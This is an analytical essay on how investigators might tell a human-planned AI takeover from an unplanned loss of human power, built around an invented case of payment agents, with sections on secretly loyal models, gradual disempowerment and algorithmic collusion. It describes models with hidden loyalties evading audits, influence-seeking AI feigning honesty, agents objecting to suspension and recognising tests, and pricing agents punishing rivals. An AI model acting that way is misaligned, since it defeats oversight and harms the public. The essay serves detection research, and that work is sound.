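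Even a clear exemption may have an innocent origin. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before it answered some political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, another LessWrong post, points out that if accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones can more easily be passed off as accidental. It suggests that a loyalty apparently built for concealment is more incriminating than a loyalty to someone prominent in the training data.

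People also leave **working patterns**. They sleep, take holidays and wait for a superior's approval, so the decisions that changed the direction of a plot may cluster in one country's office hours. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many decisions people made. If six decisions came at random times of day, the chance that all six would fit into some eight-hour window is about 2.5%. For three decisions the chance is one in three, so a cluster that small is useless as evidence. People make fewer decisions when AI does most of the work. For example, in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, the operators left most of the work to an AI agent and stepped in only a few times. Bank and port staff keep office hours too, so investigators would first have to separate the plotters' decisions from thousands of routine approvals.

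The most direct evidence that people directed a takeover would be their instructions, in the prompts that agents received or the data that trained them. Someone who puts a goal into a model has to intervene in its training from outside, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that this can leave traces in access logs, data and code history. A goal that emerged by accident leaves no such traces, because nobody intervened to put it there. In one earlier experiment, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after they found the training data that had produced it.

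AI labour would also leave fewer of these traces. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects plotters to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work, so the only human contribution could be a single message. The post says this helps defenders, because the message has to be in near-ordinary language and specific enough to act on. That is probably right if the company kept the message, but it would help much less if the plotters ran the logging system. Reading the training data may not reveal the plot either, since researchers have shown that harmless-looking examples can pass on a trait to a model trained on them.

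An agent that serves a hidden principal is also vulnerable because it needs some way to recognise that person and learn what he or she currently wants. Investigators can look for communications between the two, or pose as the principal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people are high-priority candidates for the principal, or 500 to 2,000 if one includes everyone at the leading AI companies with access to training systems. Testing even the longer list is feasible, whereas nobody can list all the goals that a misaligned system might have. A negative result wouldn't mean much, though, because the plotters could have prepared the agent for impostors.

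Knowing **how many developers' models misbehaved** would also help. A single plotter is unlikely to have got inside every AI company, so a secret loyalty should appear in only one developer's models. If payment agents from three developers all favoured the same shipping group, investigators should suspect a state with people inside all three companies, or look for an ordinary reason such as the group's good credit record.

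### Objections to the human-directed explanation

**Rival powers are more likely to stop a sudden coup than a slow takeover.** Other governments and companies have strong reasons to resist a group gathering control of payments and power, and they have their own AI systems. But in a slow takeover, a rival government sees only contracts much like the ones its own banks are signing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes that models from competing developers check one another's work, so that a secret loyalty in one would show up as a disagreement. This check fails if one actor has compromised every developer, or if one company is so far ahead that no other model can follow its models' work. The post describes such a lead as more likely than not.

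**Someone would leak.** AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and rulers can't judge the engineers' work. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* compares these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which came to decide who ruled. The engineers could delay a warning or adjust what the leader sees. Most autocracies also rent their best models from abroad and can lose access to them. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. So a ruler with AI would need fewer helpers but would still need some, and investigators should look at them first. But a handful of well-paid engineers can keep a secret more easily than an army can, and each may know only part of it.

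**Control of computer systems doesn't guarantee physical control.** Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that a regime with surveillance still depends on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that any system for predicting threats forces rulers to choose between punishing innocent people, which provokes anger, and missing real opponents. In the invented case, the plotters need fewer enforcers than a police state does because the threat of unpaid wages keeps people obedient. That threat might stop working if a crowd occupied the data centre. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes armies and police forces of drones and robots that would remove the need for human enforcers, but a takeover that relied on them would be much easier to see.

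**The plotters couldn't trust their own AI systems.** *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because the agents can act against the regime and nobody can motivate them with honour or sacrifice. A commenter on Forethought's paper argued that a coup leader has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a sensible plotter.

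One reply is that the small experiments so far suggest trained-in loyalties mostly behave as intended, although they tested narrow loyalties and nothing like running a payment system. The other is that some plotters might accept the risk. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many attackers might tolerate a 90% risk of losing control to the AI in return for a 10% chance of a superintelligent system that obeyed them. If that is right, the danger to the plotters is a poor reason to rule out a human plan. It does make it worth asking whether the people who started the takeover were still in charge of it by month 18.

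## How could people lose power without anyone planning it?

In the undirected version of the invented case, nobody was in charge in month 18 or at any time before it. Banks gave agents more work to cut costs, ports did the same because rival ports had, and parliament learned how far things had gone when its vote failed. If nobody planned this, something else must explain why so many separate decisions would push in the same direction and why nobody could correct them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed answer.

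### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because nothing runs without human work. Shops sell the coffee people like because people can pay for it, and most of them can pay because an employer needs them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has earned about 60% of US GDP for more than a century. People easily overlook this dependence on human work because every society so far has had it.

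States depend on people too. They need taxes, soldiers, officials and citizens who mostly obey the law without coercion. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, and soldiers can refuse an order. Oil states are probably the best evidence that people can lose power when a state needs them less, because they are real cases. A government that lives on oil revenue can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over it. But the effect isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what a government would do if it needed neither.

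Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove all of these needs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. AI may compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, which would leave them no such work to move to. Much of the argument depends on this, because if some essential work still required people, they could bargain by refusing to do it, as dockworkers do now.

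Firms can face pressure to automate even if nobody wants to remove people from decisions. A firm that checks every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Companies can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a new employee takes years to train. Employers must pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such requirements apply to AI. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. In the invented case, nobody trains new grid controllers because the job seems to have no future, so manual control disappears sooner than the agents' performance alone would justify.

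People can lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of economic decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which automated firms outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be enough for a takeover, and it could go unnoticed for years if growth figures were good.

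They make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers also limited its own spread. An idea that AI systems can pass on to one another would not face that limit. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Its conversations went viral and entered later models' training data. Even a model from another company would adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only that this kind of transmission is possible.

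### A loop through the invented case

Losses in the economy, the state and culture could reinforce one another, and the process could start with everyone behaving sensibly. Suppose the payment agents replace most bank clerks, and other industries cut jobs in the same way. Income tax receipts fall, so the finance ministry makes up the difference by taxing the profits of automated banks and ports. It uses some of the money to support people who have lost their jobs, and the payment agents deliver that support.

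But the ministry would now lose revenue if it restricted the agents, and millions of households would lose their income if the agents stopped. Suppliers spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, and manual banking gains a reputation as slow and unsafe. The government relaxes the rules, banks hand over more work, and more clerks lose their jobs. When parliament finally votes to suspend the agents, the suspension would reduce its own budget and many of its voters' incomes.

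Public support for the unemployed contributes to this loss of power, although it looks like a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution protects people economically by making them rely on the state. A government that once needed its citizens' taxes then pays their living costs, which gives it leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue and sharing the proceeds, so they are warning against relying on redistribution alone.

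Eighteen months is very short for such a loop, because tax systems and public opinion usually change over years. In a takeover this fast, people would have to lose power mainly through direct dependence on the agents. If investigators found that tax law and public opinion had also changed sharply within the same 18 months, they would have reason to ask whether someone had deliberately helped cause those changes.

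### When targets replace aims

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories about how people could lose control. In the first, people use machine learning, which is good at reaching goals they can measure quickly because a system can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. A police force could use it to reduce *reported* crime much more easily than actual crime, and might end up with a system that hides failures and discourages complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct, so people hand that job to other systems, which also have measurable targets. Investors still own profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has an effect on the world. People get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that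 something has gone wrong.

In the second story, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and an influence-seeking system would perform well in order to gain more influence. Choosing the systems that seem honest doesn't solve this, since seeming honest then becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems make themselves useful until people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the systems stop cooperating. People could also lose control without a crash, if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems like this.

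The second story is also undirected unless the systems share a plan, and it is hard to tell apart from the first. Christiano sees no sharp boundary between a target that has broken down and a system that has stopped pursuing it. Suppose a bank rewards its AI payment agent for uninterrupted service, and parliament votes to suspend such agents. The agent warns the bank about unpaid wages and recommends against complying. An agent pursuing only its service score would do this because a suspension would ruin the score, but an agent trying to keep its control over payments could send the same warning. The bank could remove the innocent motive by not counting the suspension against the score, though an agent seeking control might also stop objecting if it suspected a test.

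### Why replacing the actors may not help

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that it may hardly matter who takes each step. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry it out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that such processes make more sense in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer, than in terms of particular firms.

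The post contains an earlier version of the production web, in which automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. Critch tells the story several times. In one version, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and companies abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies. In another, it replaces engineers first. In a third, some banks automate themselves and keep the business. Governments then demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules boom and the others have to relax theirs or fall behind. People lose control in every version, but Critch chose all the endings, so the stories illustrate the claim without testing it.

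Critch attributes the common ending to a control loop, a mechanism that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. Competition acts as this loop by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how this could work for the manual fallbacks.

Suppose ten banks each spend 20 million euros a year on a fallback. Whenever one bank drops its fallback, a shared outage becomes harder to recover from, which adds 5 million euros to the expected yearly losses of all ten banks. The bank that drops it saves 20 million and bears only 5 million of the added losses, so it gains 15 million whatever the others do. But if all ten drop their fallbacks, each saves 20 million and bears 50 million in added losses, leaving it 30 million worse off than at the start. Replacing the bankers wouldn't help, because their successors would have the same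 incentive, but a yearly fine of more than 15 million for dropping a fallback would remove that incentive.

If people did lose control this way, one could say that many agents caused it together, with none mainly responsible, or that competitive pressure did. Critch thinks both descriptions can be right, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The first suggests a remedy of making each agent care more about human survival, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding ways for competitors to cooperate.

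### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system killing the people who might switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor. In her scenario for 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These changes might leave society unable to survive a shock it would once have absorbed.

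Gradual disempowerment can end differently, with institutions that could still run smoothly but no longer serve people. The invented case is closer to this, since payments still work in month 18. Kasirzadeh's categories don't distinguish planned harm from unplanned harm. A patient plotter could choose the accumulative route because each step would look minor.

The final shock can mislead investigators. Suppose hackers destroy the last manual clearing office in month 17, and the public blames them for the takeover. The hackers did cause that outage, probably on purpose. But two years earlier, other offices would have picked up the work, and convicting the hackers wouldn't explain why only one office was left.

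### Traces of an unplanned takeover

If nobody planned the outcome, local motives should explain the steps that led to it. Investigators would expect to find cost comparisons, complaints about queues and board minutes recording worries about a rival's prices. But a plotter would also prefer steps with a good business case, because they attract less suspicion, so finding a motive for every step does little to rule out a plan. Steps with no apparent motive are more informative, though investigators should expect some of these even without a plan. If 1% of 2,000 decisions were mistakes or unrecorded favours, 20 would look inexplicable. Those 20 would be much more suspicious if they had all removed a manual fallback than if they had nothing in common.

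There should also be **no hidden communications** about taking control. Banks would still meet at trade associations and talk to the same suppliers. Some might even fix prices in secret, which isn't a plan to take control, so investigators would have to check what any secret messages were about. Finding no messages at all is weaker evidence, because AI systems might coordinate through shared training or similar reasoning.

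**If nobody planned the change, some of the people and companies that drove it will probably lose by it.** In the fallback example, all ten banks end up worse off. Managers who approved the agents may lose their jobs to them, and the first supplier may lose its customers to a cheaper one. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People planning a takeover would try to protect themselves, so heavy losses among the most active participants are evidence against a plan led by them. Those losses are much weaker evidence against an AI-directed takeover, because the agents would have no particular reason to protect the banks. Finding that someone gained doesn't prove they planned the change either, since they may have exploited a trend that nobody started.

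The undirected explanation also predicts that countries with similar incentives, such as labour costs, rules and foreign competition, will automate in similar ways, even if they buy from different suppliers and different people make the decisions. The order of the steps may vary, as it does in Critch's stories. If a country fined banks for dropping their fallbacks, its banks should still have them. A single supplier operating everywhere could produce the same pattern, so the most useful comparisons are between countries that share either incentives or suppliers, but not both.

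Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. These would show whether human influence fell in several countries at once, but not why.

### Would people let it happen?

It isn't obvious why the owners of automated companies would lose out if their agents did what they asked. Suppose one family reinvests 95% of its income and lives on the rest, while everyone else reinvests 99%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the percentage of income reinvested, the family still has about 69% of its original share of total wealth by the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold. On these figures, competition squeezes out human spending very slowly.

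Supervision is probably the greater disadvantage. A bank that waits for a person to approve every payment can't keep up with one that doesn't, so its board lets its AI agents act first and report later. After a while the board no longer knows enough to object. One could call these agents misaligned, because they drift away from what the board would want if it understood the situation, but none of them has a plan for the whole economy. People could lose power this way without any agent scheming to take it, though the agents may well have to be imperfect.

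Powerful governments could also step in, as they do over much smaller harms, and their own AI advisers might warn them in time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that restrictions are expensive, that companies will try to get round them, and that a country which holds back alone may fall behind. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their argument seems right about the early steps, when each one looks harmless, but less convincing about the late ones, when leaders can see that they are about to lose power themselves.

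Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of politics. He argues that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment, feedback only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks AI could similarly divide societies into people who depend on it for their living and people who have lost out because of it. The reaction may even come before the technology, and he uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to the *expected* arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

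The criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that companies can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down. But this explains why a revolt would fail, not why nobody would attempt one. If Jedlička is right, we would expect clerks to have gone on strike and at least one party to have campaigned against the agents, yet the only known opposition in the invented case is one vote in month 18. If investigators found no strikes or campaigns, the speed of the change might explain it, or someone might have suppressed the opposition. If they did find opposition, it would matter how it was beaten. The undirected explanation would fit well if opponents lost because automated banks were cheaper, but much less well if the payment agents had frozen their accounts.

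We can't tell from history how often resistance succeeds. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he offers his examples as patterns to consider, not predictions. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. That could be long enough for a takeover if people had become irreversibly dependent on the agents by then.

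He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and protect workers to different degrees. Divergence is consistent with the undirected explanation, since different institutions create different incentives. But convergence would be consistent with it too, since one could then say that the countries' incentives matched. The explanation therefore predicts nothing unless investigators decide which countries face similar incentives *before* they look at how far each has automated.

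## How can a common plan be told from separate choices that add up?

Separate choices can produce very regular patterns, so a regular pattern is weak evidence of a common plan. Ten banks might drop their manual fallbacks in the same year without anyone having arranged it, though it would look arranged. Economists, competition lawyers and investigators of online propaganda have long had to tell coordination from separate choices, and some of their methods would also work on a takeover.

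### Order without a designer

The best-known demonstration is Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which examines how segregated black and white Americans' housing could become through individual choices alone. In his model, each household looks only at its nearest neighbours and moves if too few of them share its colour.

A grid of 16 homes is enough to show how this works. Eight red and eight blue households start in a chessboard pattern. Homes that touch at a corner count as neighbours, so a household in the middle has eight, one on an edge has five and one in a corner has three. Every household wants at least half of its neighbours to share its colour, so nobody objects to an evenly mixed area. Two discontented households of different colours may swap homes, a rule that American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* describes for a similar model. Here they swap only if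 both will then be content.

```
Start         After 2 swaps    After 4 swaps
R B R B       R R B B          R R B B
B R B R       R R B B          R R B B
R B R B       R B R B          R R B B
B R B R       B R B R          R R B B
```

At the start, only the four households in the middle are content. The blue household at the left end of the second row swaps with the red household in the third home of the top row, and each then has three like neighbours out of five. Three more swaps separate the colours completely. The average share of like neighbours rises from 41% to 81%, and half the households have no neighbour of the other colour. The same swaps turned on their side would put red at the top and blue at the bottom, so the layout depends on who happens to move first.

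Larger versions behave similarly. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes one with 70 households along a line, where two rounds of moves produced six stable clusters. Mathematicians later proved that, on a line with the swapping rule, cluster size depends on how far each household looks, not on population size. Purely local choices therefore tend to produce patches. If a takeover looked the same in every country, we should probably look for a cause that acts across countries, such as a world market, a shared supplier or a plan.

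Schelling concluded that one can usually infer little about people's motives from the overall pattern. His model of segregation left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and he accepted that the individual choices it did cover might rank only third among the causes. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation actually arose in America. An investigator of a takeover could also mistake a possible cause for the actual one. A model in which banks lose control without a plan shows that this could happen, but the investigator still needs evidence from the banks themselves to establish that it did.

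### What a good unplanned explanation needs

Philosophers call accounts like Schelling's invisible-hand explanations, after Adam Smith's phrase for markets that serve the public even though each trader seeks only private gain. *Spontaneous Order Analysis and Anthropology* (Cronk 1988) summarises three conditions that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set for such explanations in 1978. The account must start only from people's private aims, beliefs and circumstances. Each step must sound like the normal course of events, without strokes of luck or genius. Nobody involved may intend or even foresee the overall pattern.

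The condition about normal events is the most useful one for investigators. It would allow an explanation in which each bank cuts a cost that its shareholders have complained about, but rule out one that depends on ten boards overlooking the same warning in the same week.

The ban on foresight seems too strict. Cronk objects that people may recognise the pattern they are helping to create, as long as a desire for it isn't their main motive. Curren suggests a better condition, that no person or group combined the foresight, effort and power to bring the outcome about. In a free market, somebody may foresee the price of beets and even try to raise it, but usually lacks the power to do so. If investigators found the diary of a bank executive who had predicted the takeover and welcomed it, the diary alone wouldn't refute the undirected explanation on Curren's condition. They would also have to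 show that she acted to bring the takeover about and that her actions made a difference.

Curren adds that explaining a pattern requires showing why each stage led to the next, not just listing plausible stages. He also distinguishes how a pattern arose from what keeps it going. Cost savings might explain why the fallbacks disappeared by month 12 without explaining why every attempt to rebuild them failed after month 18.

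### Popper and the conspiracy theory of society

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that conspiracies happen but thought that few succeed, since few things turn out exactly as people intend. He wanted social science to explain consequences that nobody foresaw.

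Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replies that hardly anyone believes that *every* social event comes from a plot, so refuting that belief doesn't discredit any particular accusation. Real plots are common. The reign of Elizabeth I alone had the Ridolfi, Throckmorton and Babington plots. An event can also be both a blunder and a conspiracy, because many blunders, including Watergate, are conspiracies that failed. When two plots collide, the result may be one that neither side wanted. *Pigden Revisited* defends Popper on the ground that he was criticizing the method of looking only for intentions in social science, and that he never argued against belief in particular conspiracies.

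If that defence is right, Popper gives investigators no reason to dismiss the idea of a planned takeover. But if plans seldom work out, as he remarked, people or AI systems that spent 18 months working towards control would probably have failed several times on the way, and investigators can look for signs of those failures. They might find contracts that came to nothing, or purchases that make sense only as part of an abandoned scheme. Banks that were only cutting costs would leave failures too, but these should look like failed attempts to cut costs.

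### Agreement, parallel conduct and plus factors

Competition law has to make a similar distinction. Two petrol stations on the same corner may charge the same price because their owners agreed on it, or because each owner can see the other's sign. US and European law prohibit such agreements but generally allow parallel conduct, in which firms act alike while each decides for itself.

The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct alone doesn't prove an agreement. US courts therefore look for "plus factors", which are additional facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. These include secret meetings, a sudden break with past practice, and a step that would have hurt each firm unless its rivals took it too. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible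 explanation.

In the 1930s, a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. It asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for later showings and stop running double features. The distributors largely complied. Nobody produced a record of them talking to one another, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same request, and each risked losing business if it complied alone.

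By this reasoning, the banks' decisions to drop their fallbacks need no agreement to explain them, since in the earlier example each bank gained 15 million euros a year by doing so, whatever the others did. The case for an agreement would be stronger if several banks' agents had turned down a cheaper settlement system that people could easily switch off, because each bank would have paid more and got nothing obvious in return. Even then, investigators would need to rule out the possibility that the agents were only protecting a score for uninterrupted service.

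### Pricing programs that punished price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price in every situation. After each round, it adjusts one entry using the profit it just made and the best profit it now expects later. It sets prices at random at first and gradually settles on those that have worked.

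In the main version, two sellers chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices of the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each table. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and measured the result as a profit gain:

*profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

A gain of 85% means sellers who would each earn 100 under competition and 200 in a perfect cartel earned 185. The gain averaged between 70% and 90% across all the settings, and 85% in the version the researchers examined most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

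High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs may fail to find the best price. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programs without memory restricted their output even more than programs with memory. Sellers with no memory can't punish a rival for past behaviour, so those programs had probably learned badly rather than colluded.

To rule this out, the researchers waited until their programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. After a small forced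 cut, both programs briefly charged even less than the forced price, which makes sense as a punishment but not as a drift back to the settled price.

Two controls support this reading. Programs without memory made little more than competitive profits. The same was true of programs that gave little weight to future profits. Their gain dropped to 16% when the next round's profit counted 35% as much as the current one's.

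This is strong evidence that the programs adjusted to one another, but weaker evidence of a common plan. A common plan also requires a shared goal, and each program was pursuing only its own profit. If the agents in a takeover punished a bank for not going along with the others, investigators would still have to find out what goal the punishment served.

### Language models as sellers

The 2020 programs learned far too slowly to be a concern in most markets. With typical settings they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or some 19 months at one price a minute. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models avoid this barrier because they can follow plain instructions in many settings without long training for each one. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer published the first experiment of this kind as a working paper in 2024. Their agents,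 built on GPT-4, soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions made a substantial difference to those prices.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a similar market to test whether further training on rational or moral preferences changes such behaviour. For comparison, two ordinary GPT-4o agents set prices for 300 rounds, once with a prompt favouring collusion and once with one favouring competition. If agents collude under one prompt and compete under another, investigators should read the instructions before attributing the collusion to the model.

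A takeover would need more than matching prices, since agents in payments, freight and power would have to do different things. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews two studies that come closer to this. In one, firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market by concentrating on different products, although they couldn't message one another. In the other, online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. So agents can take on different roles without agreeing to, at least in simulated markets when they are pursuing profit.

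*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most of these experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, while real competitors use different models, prompts and data. Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement only if they are patient enough to give up a quick gain for later profits, and one impatient seller can bring prices down for the rest. The paper tests how differences between agents affect collusion, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and its title describes their collusion as fragile. If that is right, experiments with copies of one model overstate how easily agents from rival suppliers would coordinate.

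### The law on pricing algorithms

Courts and legislators have mostly faced this question with competitors that use the same software. In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The guests who sued had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that the separate licences didn't restrain trade. The Justice Department, more concerned about pooled data, sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, because landlords were giving it private information about their leases. RealPage accepted limits on the use of such data in a settlement proposed in November 2025.

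Some states have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools and analyses data from several landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

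None of this clearly covers separate programs that have learned on their own to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. A court could therefore find that the banks in the invented case broke no competition law, and investigators would learn very little from that ruling about whether the banks' agents were coordinating.

### How investigators find coordinated accounts

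People who investigate influence campaigns on social media face the same problem with thousands of accounts. They link two accounts when both do the same unusual thing, such as posting the same web address within seconds, using the same edited photo or logging in from the same device. Then they look for tightly linked groups. Rare matches count for more than common ones, since thousands of strangers will share a headline about an earthquake within a minute of each other. Platforms can check devices and login records, but outside researchers usually can't, so they look for websites that share a server, an owner or an advertising account.

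Ordinary users can look coordinated too. Fans of a band may agree to post the same phrase at eight o'clock, openly and for fun. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a program to tell disinformation campaigns on Twitter from legitimate communities. They scored it from 0 to 1, taking off for missed campaigns and false alarms. It scored 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on, but only 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because it wrongly flagged more legitimate activity.

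Even a low error rate can produce mostly false accusations when real campaigns are rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts out of a million belong to a campaign, and a method correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 campaign accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so more than 90% of the flagged accounts are innocent.

Campaigns also mix with genuine activity. In July 2018 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts and pages, one of which had created an event for a protest in Washington. Five genuine groups had signed up as co-hosts, and their members planned to march. In the invented case, a few compromised banks could likewise start a trend that hundreds of honest banks followed.

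### When a shared model explains the match

With any of these methods, a common cause can look like coordination. Schelling gives an example. If the black people in a town are Baptists and the white people are Methodists, the two groups will be apart on Sunday morning whether or not anyone wants that. For AI agents, the most likely common cause is a shared base model, the general-purpose model on which many firms build their own agents.

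A shared base model can greatly weaken the evidence for a plan, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of ten bank managers, deciding alone, has a 20% chance of dropping the fallback. The chance that all ten drop it is about one in ten million, so if they all did, that would suggest a plan. Now suppose all ten banks use agents built on one model, which recommends dropping the fallback in 80% of cases. If the banks follow the advice, the chance that all ten drop it is about 11%. Even a plan certain to produce this result would make it only about nine times as likely as the shared model does.

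Investigators could measure the 80% themselves by giving fresh copies of the model the information each bank had at the time, keeping the copies apart, and counting how often they recommended dropping the fallback. Only agreement above that rate would need another explanation. But someone could have trained the preference into the model on purpose, so a high rate wouldn't clear the developer, and investigators would then check the training records.

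Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals that no single agent can be said to have, so it would be worth running the copies together as well as separately and comparing the results.

### Which tests would work on the invented case

The forced price cut is the most promising of these methods, because an agent that only follows a shared habit has no reason to respond when another agent departs from it. A regulator could adapt it by picking two of the ten banks at random and requiring them to restore their manual fallbacks. If the other banks had only been saving money, they would have no reason to object and might even welcome their rivals' higher costs. Their behavior would be much harder to explain as separate choices if their agents began to delay payments from those two banks, even though this annoyed their own customers, and stopped as soon as the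 fallbacks were removed again.

The agents might have an innocent reason for punishing the banks that restored human control, such as treating payments cleared by hand as a fraud risk. To check this, the regulator could have two more banks make a change that looks equally risky but leaves the agents in control, such as switching to an unfamiliar fraud filter. If the agents didn't punish those two banks, the innocent reason would look much less plausible.

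A regulator's test would still be less conclusive than the pricing experiment. Calvano and colleagues could hold the other program's strategy fixed and repeat the test in 1,000 sessions, while a regulator would have only ten banks, whose agents keep learning and may recognise a test. Restoring two fallbacks might also be too small a setback to provoke a response, so the lack of one wouldn't rule out a plan.

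Investigators could also restart some agents without their records of how other firms' agents had behaved. If the matching behaviour continued unchanged, it probably wouldn't depend on rewards and punishments between the agents. If it stopped and slowly returned, investigators would have reason to suspect that it did depend on them.

Timing is much weaker evidence, but staggered software updates could make it more useful. Suppose the banks installed the same update on different dates over six weeks. If each bank's agent changed its behaviour just after that bank installed the update, the update is probably the cause. If all ten agents changed on the same day, the update can't be the cause, and investigators should look for a message or public event that reached them all at once.

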